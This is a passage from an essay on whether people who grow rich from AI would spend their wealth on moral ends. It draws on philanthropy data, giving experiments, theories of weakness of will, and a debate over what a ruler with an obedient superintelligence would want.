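An extra dollar spent on herself now adds a/x + c. If c is at least as large as b, this is always more than the b she would get from giving the dollar away, so she gives nothing, however rich she becomes. If c is smaller than b, she stops spending on herself at x = a/(b − c). If a/b is still $1 million and c is 99% of b, she stops at $100 million and gives away 99.9% of a $100 billion fortune.

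A slight change in the balance between two wants could therefore move Ruth from giving away nearly everything to giving away nothing. Real people are unlikely to switch so abruptly, but the example shows that at very high levels of wealth, moral wants have to compete with whatever else people can't get enough of, and a weak moral motive could easily lose. The optimistic argument leaves this out by comparing moral wants only with ordinary comforts, which people can have enough of.

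Moral wants may also weaken as they are met. If Ruth's concern for others is logarithmic too, so that U = a·ln(x) + b·ln(y), she gives the same share, b/(a + b), at every level of wealth. The table compares the three versions, with a/b = $1 million in the first two and a = 9b in the third.

| Ruth's wealth | Only her selfish wants run out | She also has a selfish want that never runs out (c at least b) | Her selfish and moral wants both run out |
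|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% given | 0% given | 10% given |
| $2 million | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| $100 million | 99% | 0% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 99.999% | 0% | 10% |

If her moral wants ran out faster than her selfish ones, the share would fall as she became richer.

It matters why someone stops wanting to do more good. On some moral views, a modest amount of resources would achieve most of the possible good, and someone who stopped there would have done nothing wrong. But people also give to feel good or to have done their part, and they can feel they have done it while millions of people still need help. The aid worker who decided after 20 years that she had done enough still thought she ought to continue.

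Rivalry for status could also use up a great deal of wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. If being ahead is worth some fixed amount to Ruth, then above some price she would rather give the money to strangers. But if she cares about how *far* ahead she is, each dollar widens her lead by the same amount, and status works like the c·x term. Her rival can reason the same way, so each could spend a whole galaxy's resources without gaining on the other. Both would be better off if they agreed to stop.

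Other people have unlimited wants that aren't selfish. A believer might want as many worlds as possible to worship her god, and a nationalist might want his nation to settle them all. In the model, both would count as giving nearly everything to others, although they might do little good or a lot of harm. Even if the nationalist came to accept that other things matter more, he might keep paying for expansion because he loves his nation.

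Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends in future than today. But they don't think the argument gives strong reason to expect that most resources will go to those ends, or that the altruists will have the right aims.

### What billionaires do with their money

Wealth by itself does not seem to make people generous, since billionaires give away only a small share of what they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return after inflation, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes. They give around $50 billion, which is 6% of that income and 0.3% of their wealth. Within rich countries, people with more money may give a smaller proportion of it.

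The 6% figure understates billionaires' generosity in one respect, because they reinvest most of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that charity makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of what they actually spend. But billionaires mostly keep their money, which is not one of the two uses in the model. They may intend to give it away later or leave it to their children. They may also value what ownership brings, such as control of a company. A founder who gives away her shares can lose that control, and Ruth wants to keep hers even though she has no use for another house.

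Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave away $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026, less than 0.3% of his stake (John, 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*), so his stake must be worth more than $200 billion. His Earth Fund has spent about a quarter of the $10 billion he pledged to it, with four years left.

Other very rich people behave differently. Bezos's former wife, MacKenzie Scott, has given away $26 billion (Lake, 2026, *Most billionaires are stuck in 'slow philanthropy'*). The investor George Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). All these people can buy whatever they want for themselves, so the differences between them must come mostly from what else they want and how soon they want to act on it.

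The Giving Pledge that Soros didn't sign is a public promise to give at least half of one's wealth to charity, during one's life or at death. Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded it in 2010. It offers a better test than billionaires in general, because everyone who signs it has said what they intend to do. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, traced what had happened to the signers' money:

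- By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, including about 13% of American billionaires.
- Of the 57 American signers from 2010, 32 were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation, to $908 billion.
- Only one living couple among those 57, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away half. They had given about $4.8 billion and had $2.9 billion left.
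- Of the 22 American signers who had died, 8 had given at least half, either while alive or through their wills, although some estates were still being settled.
- The 2010 signers had given $206 billion in total, about 80% of it to private foundations.

The living signers can still keep their promise in their wills. Collins and colleagues also work for the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for higher taxes on wealth and stricter rules for charity. But even among people who have publicly promised to give, fortunes have mostly grown faster than their owners have given them away, whereas in the simple model anyone whose wealth has passed a/b gives away every further dollar.

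Some signers may also have changed their minds. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Peter Thiel said most of the signers he had talked to at least regretted signing. Taryn Jensen, who then ran the Pledge, replied that many had already met their commitments and that others were still working towards them.

Money given to a foundation hasn't necessarily reached anyone who needs it. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, found that the 144 American foundations with more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1% in 2024. A larger group of foundations earned an average of 7.2% a year on their investments over five years, so a typical large foundation can follow the law and keep growing. The foundations of the living 2010 signers paid out a median of 9.2% in 2023. Estates can also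 be slow. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen left $3.1 billion to charity, and Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that his estate paid it out seven years after he died.

### Pledges by the founders of an AI company

Fortunes made from AI will provide a more direct test. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that this would be worth $112 billion at the offering price. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the company's last private valuation.

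As the simple model predicts, people who became very rich have said they will give away most of their wealth. But the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Most of their shares are also locked up for up to a year after the offering, so nobody can yet tell whether they will keep their pledges.

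The company itself has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a fund for public benefit, but it hasn't said when the fund will start paying out. It has also promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other organisations.

About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. For longer-serving staff, it adds three shares for each one pledged. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares. In the model, a three-to-one match makes a moral motive four times as effective, because charity receives four dollars for each dollar an employee gives up. Someone who would otherwise start giving at $1 million would start at $250,000. A government could similarly get Ruth to give more by adding to her donations, without changing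 how much she cares.

These people are probably not typical of those who will become rich from AI. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good for the money. They had unusually strong moral aims before they became rich. If they keep their pledges, they will show that people with such aims can hold on to them after becoming very rich, but not that wealth gives such aims to people who lack them.

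### What ordinary people do with a windfall

Billionaires might be unusually attached to money, since that could have helped them become billionaires. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes an experiment by Dwyer and colleagues on people who suddenly received a large sum. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, three of them low-income. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity.

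The researchers asked half of the recipients to report their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups spent similar amounts on others, although the researchers had expected the public group to be more generous. Big Think reports that the public group gave 23% of the money to charity and the private group 15%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Reputation may therefore have had some influence on donations, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the generosity.

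The conditions of the gift probably made people more generous than they would be with their own money. They had to spend all of it within three months and couldn't save or invest any, which ruled out what billionaires do with most of their income. The researchers recruited them through the social media accounts of TED, which publishes talks about ideas, so they may have been more idealistic than average. Receiving an extraordinary gift from strangers may also have made them want to pass some of it on.

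Spending counted as benefiting others even if it also benefited the recipient, as a family holiday or dinner with friends would. Most of the $6,400 was therefore compatible with *de re* motives, like affection for one's family. Charities received about a sixth of the money. If Ruth divided her fortune in the same way, her friends and relatives would do very well, and her digital workers might get nothing.

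Although the recipients were generous, people may give a smaller share as the stakes rise. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) tested this by entering people in a lottery for €5, €100 or €1,000 and asking them beforehand what fraction they would donate if they won. People offered larger prizes pledged more money but a smaller fraction, which fell to about 20% at €1,000. About as many people pledged half at each level, but nobody pledged everything when the prizes were larger.

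Even €1,000 doesn't make anyone rich, so the lottery can't show what people would do with a fortune. But few real decisions fit the simple model, in which a person who hasn't yet spent a/b on herself keeps all of a small prize and a person who has reached that point gives it all away. People seem to divide what they receive according to some idea of a reasonable share, which is closer to the version in which the share never rises.

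This evidence can't rule out the optimistic argument. If a typical billionaire's a/b is $50 billion, he will give almost nothing today, but his descendants would give nearly everything if they were a million times richer and had the same wants. Nobody has been that rich, and at the levels of wealth people have reached, there is little sign that the share given rises steeply with how rich someone is.

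### Whether patient people come to own more

Money that people keep could still go to moral ends if they plan to give it later. In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that people with long-term aims will eventually have most of the influence over society. Investors who reinvest their income become richer than those who spend it. People who care what the world will be like in a hundred years also have more reason to raise children who share their concerns, and to use political influence to make lasting changes. Over many generations, wants that concern only one's own life would lose influence, because people use up their resources satisfying them.

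Christiano disputed the common assumption that competition favours the selfish, arguing that survival and wealth are useful for almost any goal. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to acquire resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. He thought evolution had favoured narrower drives because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals and parents can't reliably pass on their values. AI might remove both limits, since people could build successors that plan far ahead and share their values exactly.

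He expected these long-term wants to resemble people's stated moral views. He thought the resulting world might be about ten times worse than the one he would choose himself, but probably not a thousand times worse. A mostly-great future must achieve at least half of the best feasible value, so a world ten times worse than the best one would fall well short of that threshold.

The argument appeals to anyone who worries about weak motivation, because it doesn't depend on persuading people like Ruth. If she spends her fortune on herself, people who care more about the future will gradually overtake her. But this selection favours patient people whatever their goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a patient person could be selfish and care as much about her distant future as about today, or she could be devoted to a mistaken ideology. Christiano's claim that selfish wants would fade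 also relies on people dying. If medicine let Ruth live for 10,000 years, she could save for herself as patiently as any philanthropist saves for strangers.

A later critic of Christiano's argument explored the problem of patient fanatics with the replicator equation, a formula from evolutionary game theory in which a group's share of the population grows when it spreads faster than average and shrinks when it spreads more slowly. In one example, people with good long-term aims start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% but spread at 1.8, and everybody else spreads at 1. The well-meaning group grows quickly at first, because nearly everyone else spreads more slowly. It reaches about 20% and then shrinks as the fanatics take over. Continuing the calculation to the 20th time step brings its share back to about 1%.

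These rates are invented, and the critic admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster forever. But Christiano's argument requires the well-meaning group to outlast every rival. That doesn't look like a safe assumption, because fanatical movements have often grown fastest when people were frightened or wanted a strong group to belong to.

A group's power can also be out of proportion to its size. People with good aims may be better informed and easier to cooperate with, which would help them. Fanatics may be more willing to seize power by force. People with no interest in the distant future can still shape it, for example by designing institutions to keep themselves in office. People who care about the distant future may hesitate to do anything so drastic, because they know they could be wrong about its effects or about their own values. Their caution is admirable, but it leaves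 more of the early decisions to others.

Another difficulty is that a patient altruist eventually has to spend. Suppose she earns 5% a year while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. If she gives away 2% of her wealth each year, hers also grows by about 3%, and her share of total wealth stays about the same. To increase her share, she has to leave most of today's needs unmet. Patient people who never spend anything on others gain the most, so selection could favour people who value accumulation for its own sake over people who save in order to help.

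### How long patience takes to work

Even if every patient saver were an altruist with the right aims, it would take a long time for them to matter. Suppose that they begin with 1% of the world's wealth, which grows by 5% a year because they reinvest it all, while the other 99% grows by 3%. To own half, they must multiply their wealth relative to everyone else's by 99. Their relative wealth grows by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each year, or about 1.9%, so the number of years, t, satisfies

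(1.05/1.03)^t = 99

which gives t = ln(99)/ln(1.05/1.03), or about 239 years.

| Years from now | Patient savers' share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 2.6% |
| 125 | 10% |
| 239 | 50% |
| 353 | 90% |

A few centuries is short compared with humanity's possible future, so Christiano could be right about the very long run. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that patient values won't have time to become dominant if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last. If owners gain permanent rights over digital minds within 20 years, or the first settlers claim most of the reachable galaxies within 50, the savers will have less than 3% of the wealth by then.

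Faster economic growth wouldn't necessarily help. If AI raised the two growth rates to 50% and 30% a year, the patient savers would reach half in about 32 years instead of 239. But they need to gain on everyone else before the decisive choices are made, and an economy growing that fast would probably reach those choices much sooner too. An economy that grows ten times as fast could reach them in a tenth of the time.

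The savers might gain influence faster by trading, since impatient people may sell claims on distant resources cheaply. They could also stop saving and spend what they have on influencing the early decisions, for example by campaigning for laws that can be amended later. With 1% of the wealth they couldn't outspend everyone else, so their success would depend on what motivates the owners of the other 99% at the time.

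## Weakness of will and ways to bind oneself

A person can believe that she should give her money away, want to do it, and still keep it. Ruth has concluded that giving most of her fortune to strangers would be best, even after counting everything she and her children would lose, but she keeps postponing her signature. Internalists often cite such weakness of will, or akrasia, when someone doesn't act on a sincere moral judgement.

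Weakness of will differs from ordinary selfishness. If Ruth thought that morality required the gift but that keeping the money was better all things considered, she would be doing what she judged best by keeping it.

### How anyone can act against their own judgement

Socrates denied that weakness of will ever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) cites his claim, in Plato's *Protagoras*, that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. He explained apparent cases as errors of measurement. Nearby pleasures, like nearby objects, look larger than they are, so a person who gives in to one has misjudged its worth. If he was right, Ruth needs only an adviser who measures accurately and whom she believes, and real moral agreement would be enough to make people act on it.

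Aristotle thought this plainly contradicted the facts. He answered that a person can have knowledge without using it. A drunk man can recite verses of Empedocles without taking in what they mean, and someone in the grip of an appetite may say "I shouldn't" in a similar way. In a passage that appears in the encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will*, Aristotle also says that the self-controlled person masters temptations that defeat most people, while the akratic, or weak-willed, person gives in to ones that most people master. By that standard Ruth might not be weak-willed, since few people could easily sign away $100 billion.

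Unlike drunks, many people who act against their judgement do so calmly. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a college dinner where the dessert is cut into one segment for each person. He is tempted to take two, and does, without snatching or losing control of himself. His example also counts against the view of R. M. Hare, who agreed with Socrates that a person who fails to do what she says she ought to do either can't do it or doesn't really think she ought to, because Austin could have taken just one segment and may well have thought that he should.

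Donald Davidson tried to explain such calm, deliberate cases in a paper of 1970. He accepted two principles:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another and thinks she is free to do either, she will do the first if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.

Together they seem to imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges to be worse. Davidson's solution was to separate two judgements that sound alike. Ruth may think that signing is better *in the light of all the reasons she has considered* without concluding unconditionally that signing is better, just as a detective can see that the evidence as a whole points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. On Davidson's account, a weak-willed person never draws the conclusion that her reasons support. She doesn't contradict herself,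 but she is irrational, because a rational person does what all the available reasons favour. Ruth has a reason for keeping the money, but she doesn't think it is good enough.

Most philosophers writing since Davidson think he left out some real cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson would have to say that Sam hasn't concluded that stopping is better, but nothing about Sam suggests this.

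If Davidson is right, an adviser could cure Ruth's weakness of will by getting her to finish her reasoning, but if Sam's case is possible, she can finish it and still not sign. Alfred Mele suggests that this can happen because close rewards can motivate people out of proportion to the value they place on them. On his view, Ruth can judge the money's worth correctly and still be too strongly motivated by it, whereas Socrates thought that nearness distorts judgement itself.

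### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton argued in 1999 for a different account of weakness of will. A resolution is an intention meant to withstand inclinations that a person expects to feel later. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks people are weak-willed when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. Someone who resolves to run five miles tomorrow is weak-willed if she stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she has broken a leg.

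Holton's account covers people who never act against their current judgement. When spring comes, Ruth may think it wiser to wait, because share prices are low or the charities seem unprepared. She isn't akratic, because she has changed her mind, but on Holton's account she is weak-willed, because she has dropped her resolution under the pressure she foresaw. He claimed at first that this was what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. After running experiments with Joshua May, he concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that the ordinary idea is looser and that several factors affect when people apply it.

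The more important claim for moral convergence is that temptation often changes what people judge to be best. A society might agree about what it owes to digital workers while the question is remote, then disagree again when owners have to pay. Holton thinks a resolution can prevent this because it pairs an intention to act with a second intention not to abandon it. Alida Liberman objects, in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. If Ruth badly wants to keep her money, she will also want to reconsider whether to keep it.

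Alison McIntyre thinks it is usually better to break a resolution and admit it than to decide that the resolution was a bad one. If Ruth still thinks she ought to have signed, she can ask for help next time, but she has no reason to ask if she has talked herself out of that belief.

A strong will is valuable only if the judgement behind it is sound. Huckleberry Finn wrongly believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He does the right thing because his affection for Jim keeps him from acting on that belief.

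### Why a plan can reverse when the day comes

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has proposed a mechanism for broken plans. He argues that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward's present value is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is its value when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. The value rises steeply just before the reward arrives.

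Suppose keeping the money is worth 60 to Ruth on the day she is due to sign. The satisfaction of giving it away is worth 100, but she will feel it only a month later, when the money reaches people who need it. Let k be 1 per month.

| Months until signing day | Present value of keeping the money | Present value of giving it away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60/7 = 8.6 | 100/8 = 12.5 |
| 1 | 60/2 = 30 | 100/3 = 33.3 |
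| 0.5 | 60/1.5 = 40 | 100/2.5 = 40 |
| 0 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 |

Six months before the signing, Ruth sincerely prefers to give the money. Two weeks before, she is indifferent, and on the day itself she would rather keep it. If she then postpones the signing from spring until autumn, it is about six months away again, and she again prefers to give. She could keep postponing for the rest of her life without ever lying about her intentions.

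Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. If each month's delay reduced a reward's value by the same proportion, say 20%, then on signing day giving would be worth 80 to her and keeping would be worth 60. The ratio between them would be the same at every earlier date, so she would stick to her plan.

Ainslie's remedy is to make a personal rule and treat today's choice as a prediction of later ones. Imagine that Ruth gives in monthly instalments and faces the same choice, with the same values, each month. If she considers only this month, keeping the money is worth 60 and giving it is worth 50, so she keeps it. But if she believes that she will repeat this month's choice in the next three months, she compares the totals for all four. Keeping is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125, and giving is worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so she gives. With only three instalments she would still keep the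 money, by 110 to 108.3. The rule also works only while she expects to follow it. Once she has made an exception, she has less reason to believe that this month's gift will be followed by others.

### What happens to promises to give

Experiments confirm that people are more generous with money they will part with later. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, asked about 350 people to give $5 of their participation fee to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. 31% agreed when they would give the money that day, compared with 45% when they would give it a week later and couldn't change their minds.

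In *Give more tomorrow*, Breman (2011) found a similar effect among people who already gave monthly to a charity. Donors who could start paying more later agreed to larger increases. The Star Tribune reports that, in one of her experiments in Sweden, the average increase was 32% higher among donors who could wait two months than among those who had to start immediately, and that the effect lasted a full year.

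Ainslie's theory fits these results, but people may also enjoy saying yes. In a second experiment, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia asked the same 163 people in both weeks whether they would give $5 in the second week. One of the two answers would be picked at random to count. In the first week, participants chose whether that week's answer would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being picked. Someone who wanted to give but feared her will would weaken should have chosen 90%.

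About 23% of participants agreed in the first week and refused in the second. Nearly two thirds of them had chosen the 10% option, and fewer than a fifth had chosen 90%. Most seem to have wanted the credit for agreeing without much risk of having to pay. The researchers admit that people who didn't foresee their own impatience and slightly preferred to keep their options open might have done the same. Another 14% of participants refused at first and then agreed.

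If people promise partly for the credit, publicizing their promises could reduce giving. In a third experiment, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia varied which of each participant's decisions they announced to the other 20 or so people in the room. When they announced only the first week's answer, giving in the second week was about 14 percentage points lower than when they announced nothing. When they announced every decision, the share who agreed at first was 11 points higher, but the share who gave in the end was no higher. In an experiment with larger sums, the economist Armin Falk and his co-authors found that people get some of the reward of giving when they decide to give and some when the gift takes effect. Those motivated more by one reward tended to be motivated less by the other, so the people who most enjoy making a pledge may care least about what it achieves.

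People often fail to keep promises that aren't binding. Tore Fosgaard and Adriaan Soetevent studied Danes who had promised to donate later through a payment app, and the University of Copenhagen (2022) reports that at least 60% of them never did. In the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the researchers report that people who named an exact amount kept their promises more often, and that they came closer to giving that amount when the promise was more formal. But many people refused to name an amount, and they gave significantly less. Naming an amount may have strengthened people's resolve, or people who already meant to pay may have been more willing to name one.

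The timing of the request matters too. Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win?*, ran five experiments with 1,363 people who might win small sums in a lottery. People were 23% more likely to commit part of their winnings when asked before the draw than when asked afterwards. By the same reasoning, the best time to ask someone for a share of an AI fortune is before she has one, and the best form of commitment is a contract she can't cancel. Anthropic's founders met the first condition at least in part, since they made their pledges before the company sold shares to the public, but the pledges are not binding contracts.

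Derek Parfit described such a contract in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in a few years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He is guarding against becoming a different sort of person as well as against a moment of weakness. If he does change his mind, his wife may find it hard to know whether she owes her loyalty to the young man she made the promise to or to the older man asking her to break it.

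### One decision in place of thousands

Most moral effort today consists of small, repeated acts. A vegetarian must turn down meat at meal after meal, whereas Ruth could give away her fortune with one signature. A single act takes less stamina, but it removes some of the usual defences against temptation.

One of these is habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that people with a reputation for self-control may seldom have to resist temptation, because their habits keep it from arising. Ruth can't form a habit of doing something she will do only once. Personal rules also help her less. In the example above, she gave because she treated four payments as one choice. If she faces only the first, she has no later payments to protect, so she keeps the money.

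Lapses also do more harm when a decision can't be reversed. A person who fails on one day in ten still does 90% of what she set out to do, and can learn from her failures. If she instead had a 10% chance of failing at a single irreversible decision, she would still achieve 90% on average, but if she failed she would lose everything and couldn't use the lesson. Weak-willed people mostly fail by putting things off, which does little lasting harm while the choice stays open. Delay would do much more harm if rivals were claiming star systems in the meantime, or if legislators were about to make owners' rights over digital minds permanent.

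In one respect, though, large decisions about the distant future may be easier. If the rewards of keeping and giving both came ten years later than in the example, keeping would be worth 60/121, or 0.50, and giving 100/122, or 0.82. Someone who decides today what should happen to galaxies that nobody will reach for centuries gives up nothing she could enjoy this year except the status of owning them. A treaty dividing up those galaxies would therefore require less willpower if people negotiated it now than if they waited until the first ships were about to leave.

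But people who bind themselves early have had little time to reflect. The treaty might commit everyone to a moral mistake, and nobody would be able to avoid carrying it out, as Huckleberry Finn did when he failed to turn in Jim despite believing he should. Forethought's worry about early decisions that later generations can't undo applies even to well-meant ones. Waiting gives people more time to learn, but it also brings them closer to the moment when temptation is strongest.

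They can reduce this conflict by binding themselves against some uses of their wealth and leaving others open. Ruth could put her shares into a fund that can never pay her or her family but whose trustees may change its purposes as moral understanding improves. Americans already do something similar with donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives up the money for good and later recommends which charities should get it. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia cite an estimate that these funds receive 12.7% of all giving by individuals. The arrangement removes the temptation to spend the money on oneself, but a donor may still be tempted to leave it in the fund. Ruth would also need trustees who can resist her when she changes her mind, and she might give that job to an AI agent.

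### Changing the motives themselves

Ruth could try to change what her future self will want instead of restraining that self. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical techniques to strengthen people's moral motives. Their argument, developed in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), is roughly that humans evolved in small groups and care most about relatives, neighbours and the near future, but technology now lets them harm people far away and lets a few of them kill a great many. Persson and Savulescu think moral education works too slowly to keep up, so scientists should look for ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of fairness directly, since both have a partly biological basis.

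Nobody has yet found a drug that does this reliably. Early experiments suggested that the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting, but a large attempt to repeat the result failed, and other studies found that it led people to favour their own group. If a drug made Ruth more attached to her own circle, her digital workers would be worse off. Advanced technology might allow far more precise changes, particularly to uploaded minds, but people would still have to choose which motives to strengthen, and a nationalist might well choose loyalty to his nation.

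John Harris objects that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and with it much of the value of doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who already find cruelty unthinkable aren't less free than those who are tempted by it. Their reply is convincing if the enhancement makes people more responsive to moral reasons, and less so if it just stops them from acting in certain ways.

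The people who most need moral enhancement have the least reason to choose it. Someone who cares nothing for strangers won't take a pill to make him care, because by his present standards it would only lose him money. Persson and Savulescu recognized this in 2008 and concluded that if safe moral enhancements ever existed, they should be compulsory, like education. But someone would have to enforce this, and the people with enough power to do so may be the ones who need the treatment most. They could exempt themselves or define virtue as obedience.

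The difficulty is less serious for people like Ruth, who already wants to do what she judges best but fails to. For her, the pill would work like the Russian's document, with the advantage that she wouldn't want to revoke it afterwards. She would have to overcome her reluctance only once, and could do so months before signing day, when giving still looks better to her than keeping. Moral enhancement could therefore help a society whose members agree about what is right but are too weak to do it. It would help much less if the most powerful members agree but don't care, unless somebody else can make them take the pill.

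## What people would do with secure, near-total power

Suppose Ruth's company builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, and the AI obeys only her. Nobody could outbid her, vote her out or make her take a moral enhancement. The future would depend almost entirely on her motives. The same would be true of a president or a small committee in her position.

In 2026 several writers on AI argued about what a ruler with secure, near-total power would do. Much of the argument concerned the ruler's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what a person or group would want after idealised reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV as a goal for a powerful AI. By "coherent" he mainly meant combining the wishes of many people, but most of the 2026 writers applied CEV to one person.

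### Why a cruel ruler might have kind wishes

Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, imagines the Russian president with everything he could want, under no pressure to keep control of his country, and able to learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka's best guess is that Putin would create a world full of flourishing beings, as the vast majority of people would. Many people who worry about AI assume that he would still do terrible things.

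Habryka's main argument is that dictators are cruel because they need to be. A leader who depends on a small circle of supporters stays in office by paying them off, crushing rivals and keeping everybody else weak, whatever his own tastes. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. He also thinks competition for high office selects mostly for competence. He would put Putin at about the 90th percentile of evil, which would leave hundreds of millions of people who are worse.

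A ruler with this much power would need to care only a little about others to treat them well, because he would give up almost nothing by doing so. If he wanted meat, perfect technology would let him grow muscle and fat in a factory, without an animal that could suffer. If some other process did cause suffering, a tiny amount of concern would be enough to make him choose a different one.

Revenge is the exception that worries Habryka most. Putin might want to torture his enemies forever. But that would mean perhaps thousands of victims, in a universe with room for vastly more happy people. For the suffering to outweigh the good, Putin would have to keep creating new victims, such as trillions of copies of one man he hated. Habryka thinks this would take a fanaticism that is hard to combine with running a country.

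These arguments support a fairly modest conclusion. Habryka doesn't assume moral realism, and he accepts that people's values might diverge radically as they reflect. He compares Putin's CEV with an empty universe, or with one shaped by the extrapolated wishes of a random animal or a present-day chatbot. A future could be much better than any of these alternatives and still fall far short of mostly great.

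### Wants that might survive reflection

In a comment on Habryka's post, Thane Ruthenis doubts that cruelty is usually just a means to something else. He thinks many people enjoy having power over others, and that terrorising someone gives a different pleasure from being admired. A religious zealot might want sinners to burn in hell because that is his picture of a just world, and he could go on wanting it after he stopped believing in God. Ruthenis would prefer human extinction to Putin controlling a superintelligence.

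Habryka replies that such a desire probably wouldn't grow with the ruler's resources. A tyrant might keep a court full of people to frighten but have no wish to fill galaxies with them. Another commenter finds this too convenient, since someone who really loved cruelty might find as much beauty and variety in it as other people find in art, and want more of it for the same reasons. Habryka concedes that such a person would be dangerous, but thinks they are very rare, even among dictators. He puts the chance that Putin is one at about 3%, and says that when he has looked into reports of sadistic leaders, he could almost always trace them to propaganda.

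A more damaging objection is that Habryka treats good and bad wants differently. He thinks a ruler who wanted admirers would create very simple minds, built only to admire him and incapable of suffering. By the same reasoning, a ruler who wanted happy subjects might create equally simple minds, built only to be content, instead of the fulfilled people with interesting lives whom Habryka expects. The two cases could differ because people love their friends as particular individuals and wouldn't accept simple, contented minds in their place, whereas someone who wants admiration may not care who provides it. But this wouldn't apply to every bad want, since a bully often wants a real victim who understands what is being done to her.

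A ruler could also waste the future without being cruel. Ruthenis imagines one who cares only about himself and the people near him. He keeps a small court, stores most of the matter and energy within reach so that he can live longer, and leaves the galaxies empty. Habryka replies that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe. That reply assumes the ruler would let other people's descendants use resources that could extend his own life.

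Indifference may be a greater danger than sadism, because it is much more common. A ruler might create beings he cared nothing about, though Habryka expects that he wouldn't. Ruth's digital workers exist because they are useful, and a ruler who liked unspoilt landscapes might fill planets with wild animals that starve and eat one another. If he had no concern for them, a slight gain in efficiency or beauty would be reason enough to let them suffer. Habryka accepts that people can be completely indifferent to some others, though he doesn't believe that anyone is indifferent to everybody.

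*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply posted a few weeks later, is much more pessimistic. Its author guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would hurt others for no strategic reason, even if they felt completely secure. The author also expects some others to ruin the future out of conviction. Someone who thinks that death gives life its meaning might make everyone mortal again, and someone who thinks that life is suffering might end it. One reader objects that this estimate lumps together people who would punish a few enemies and people who would want suffering on a vast scale. The reader puts the second group at under 5%.

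None of these numbers comes from data. In a related discussion, one participant cited a survey in which about a tenth of people said they would create hell if it didn't exist. The proportion was about the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan despite their very different religious cultures, so another participant suspected that many respondents were joking.

### Whether secure power improves people

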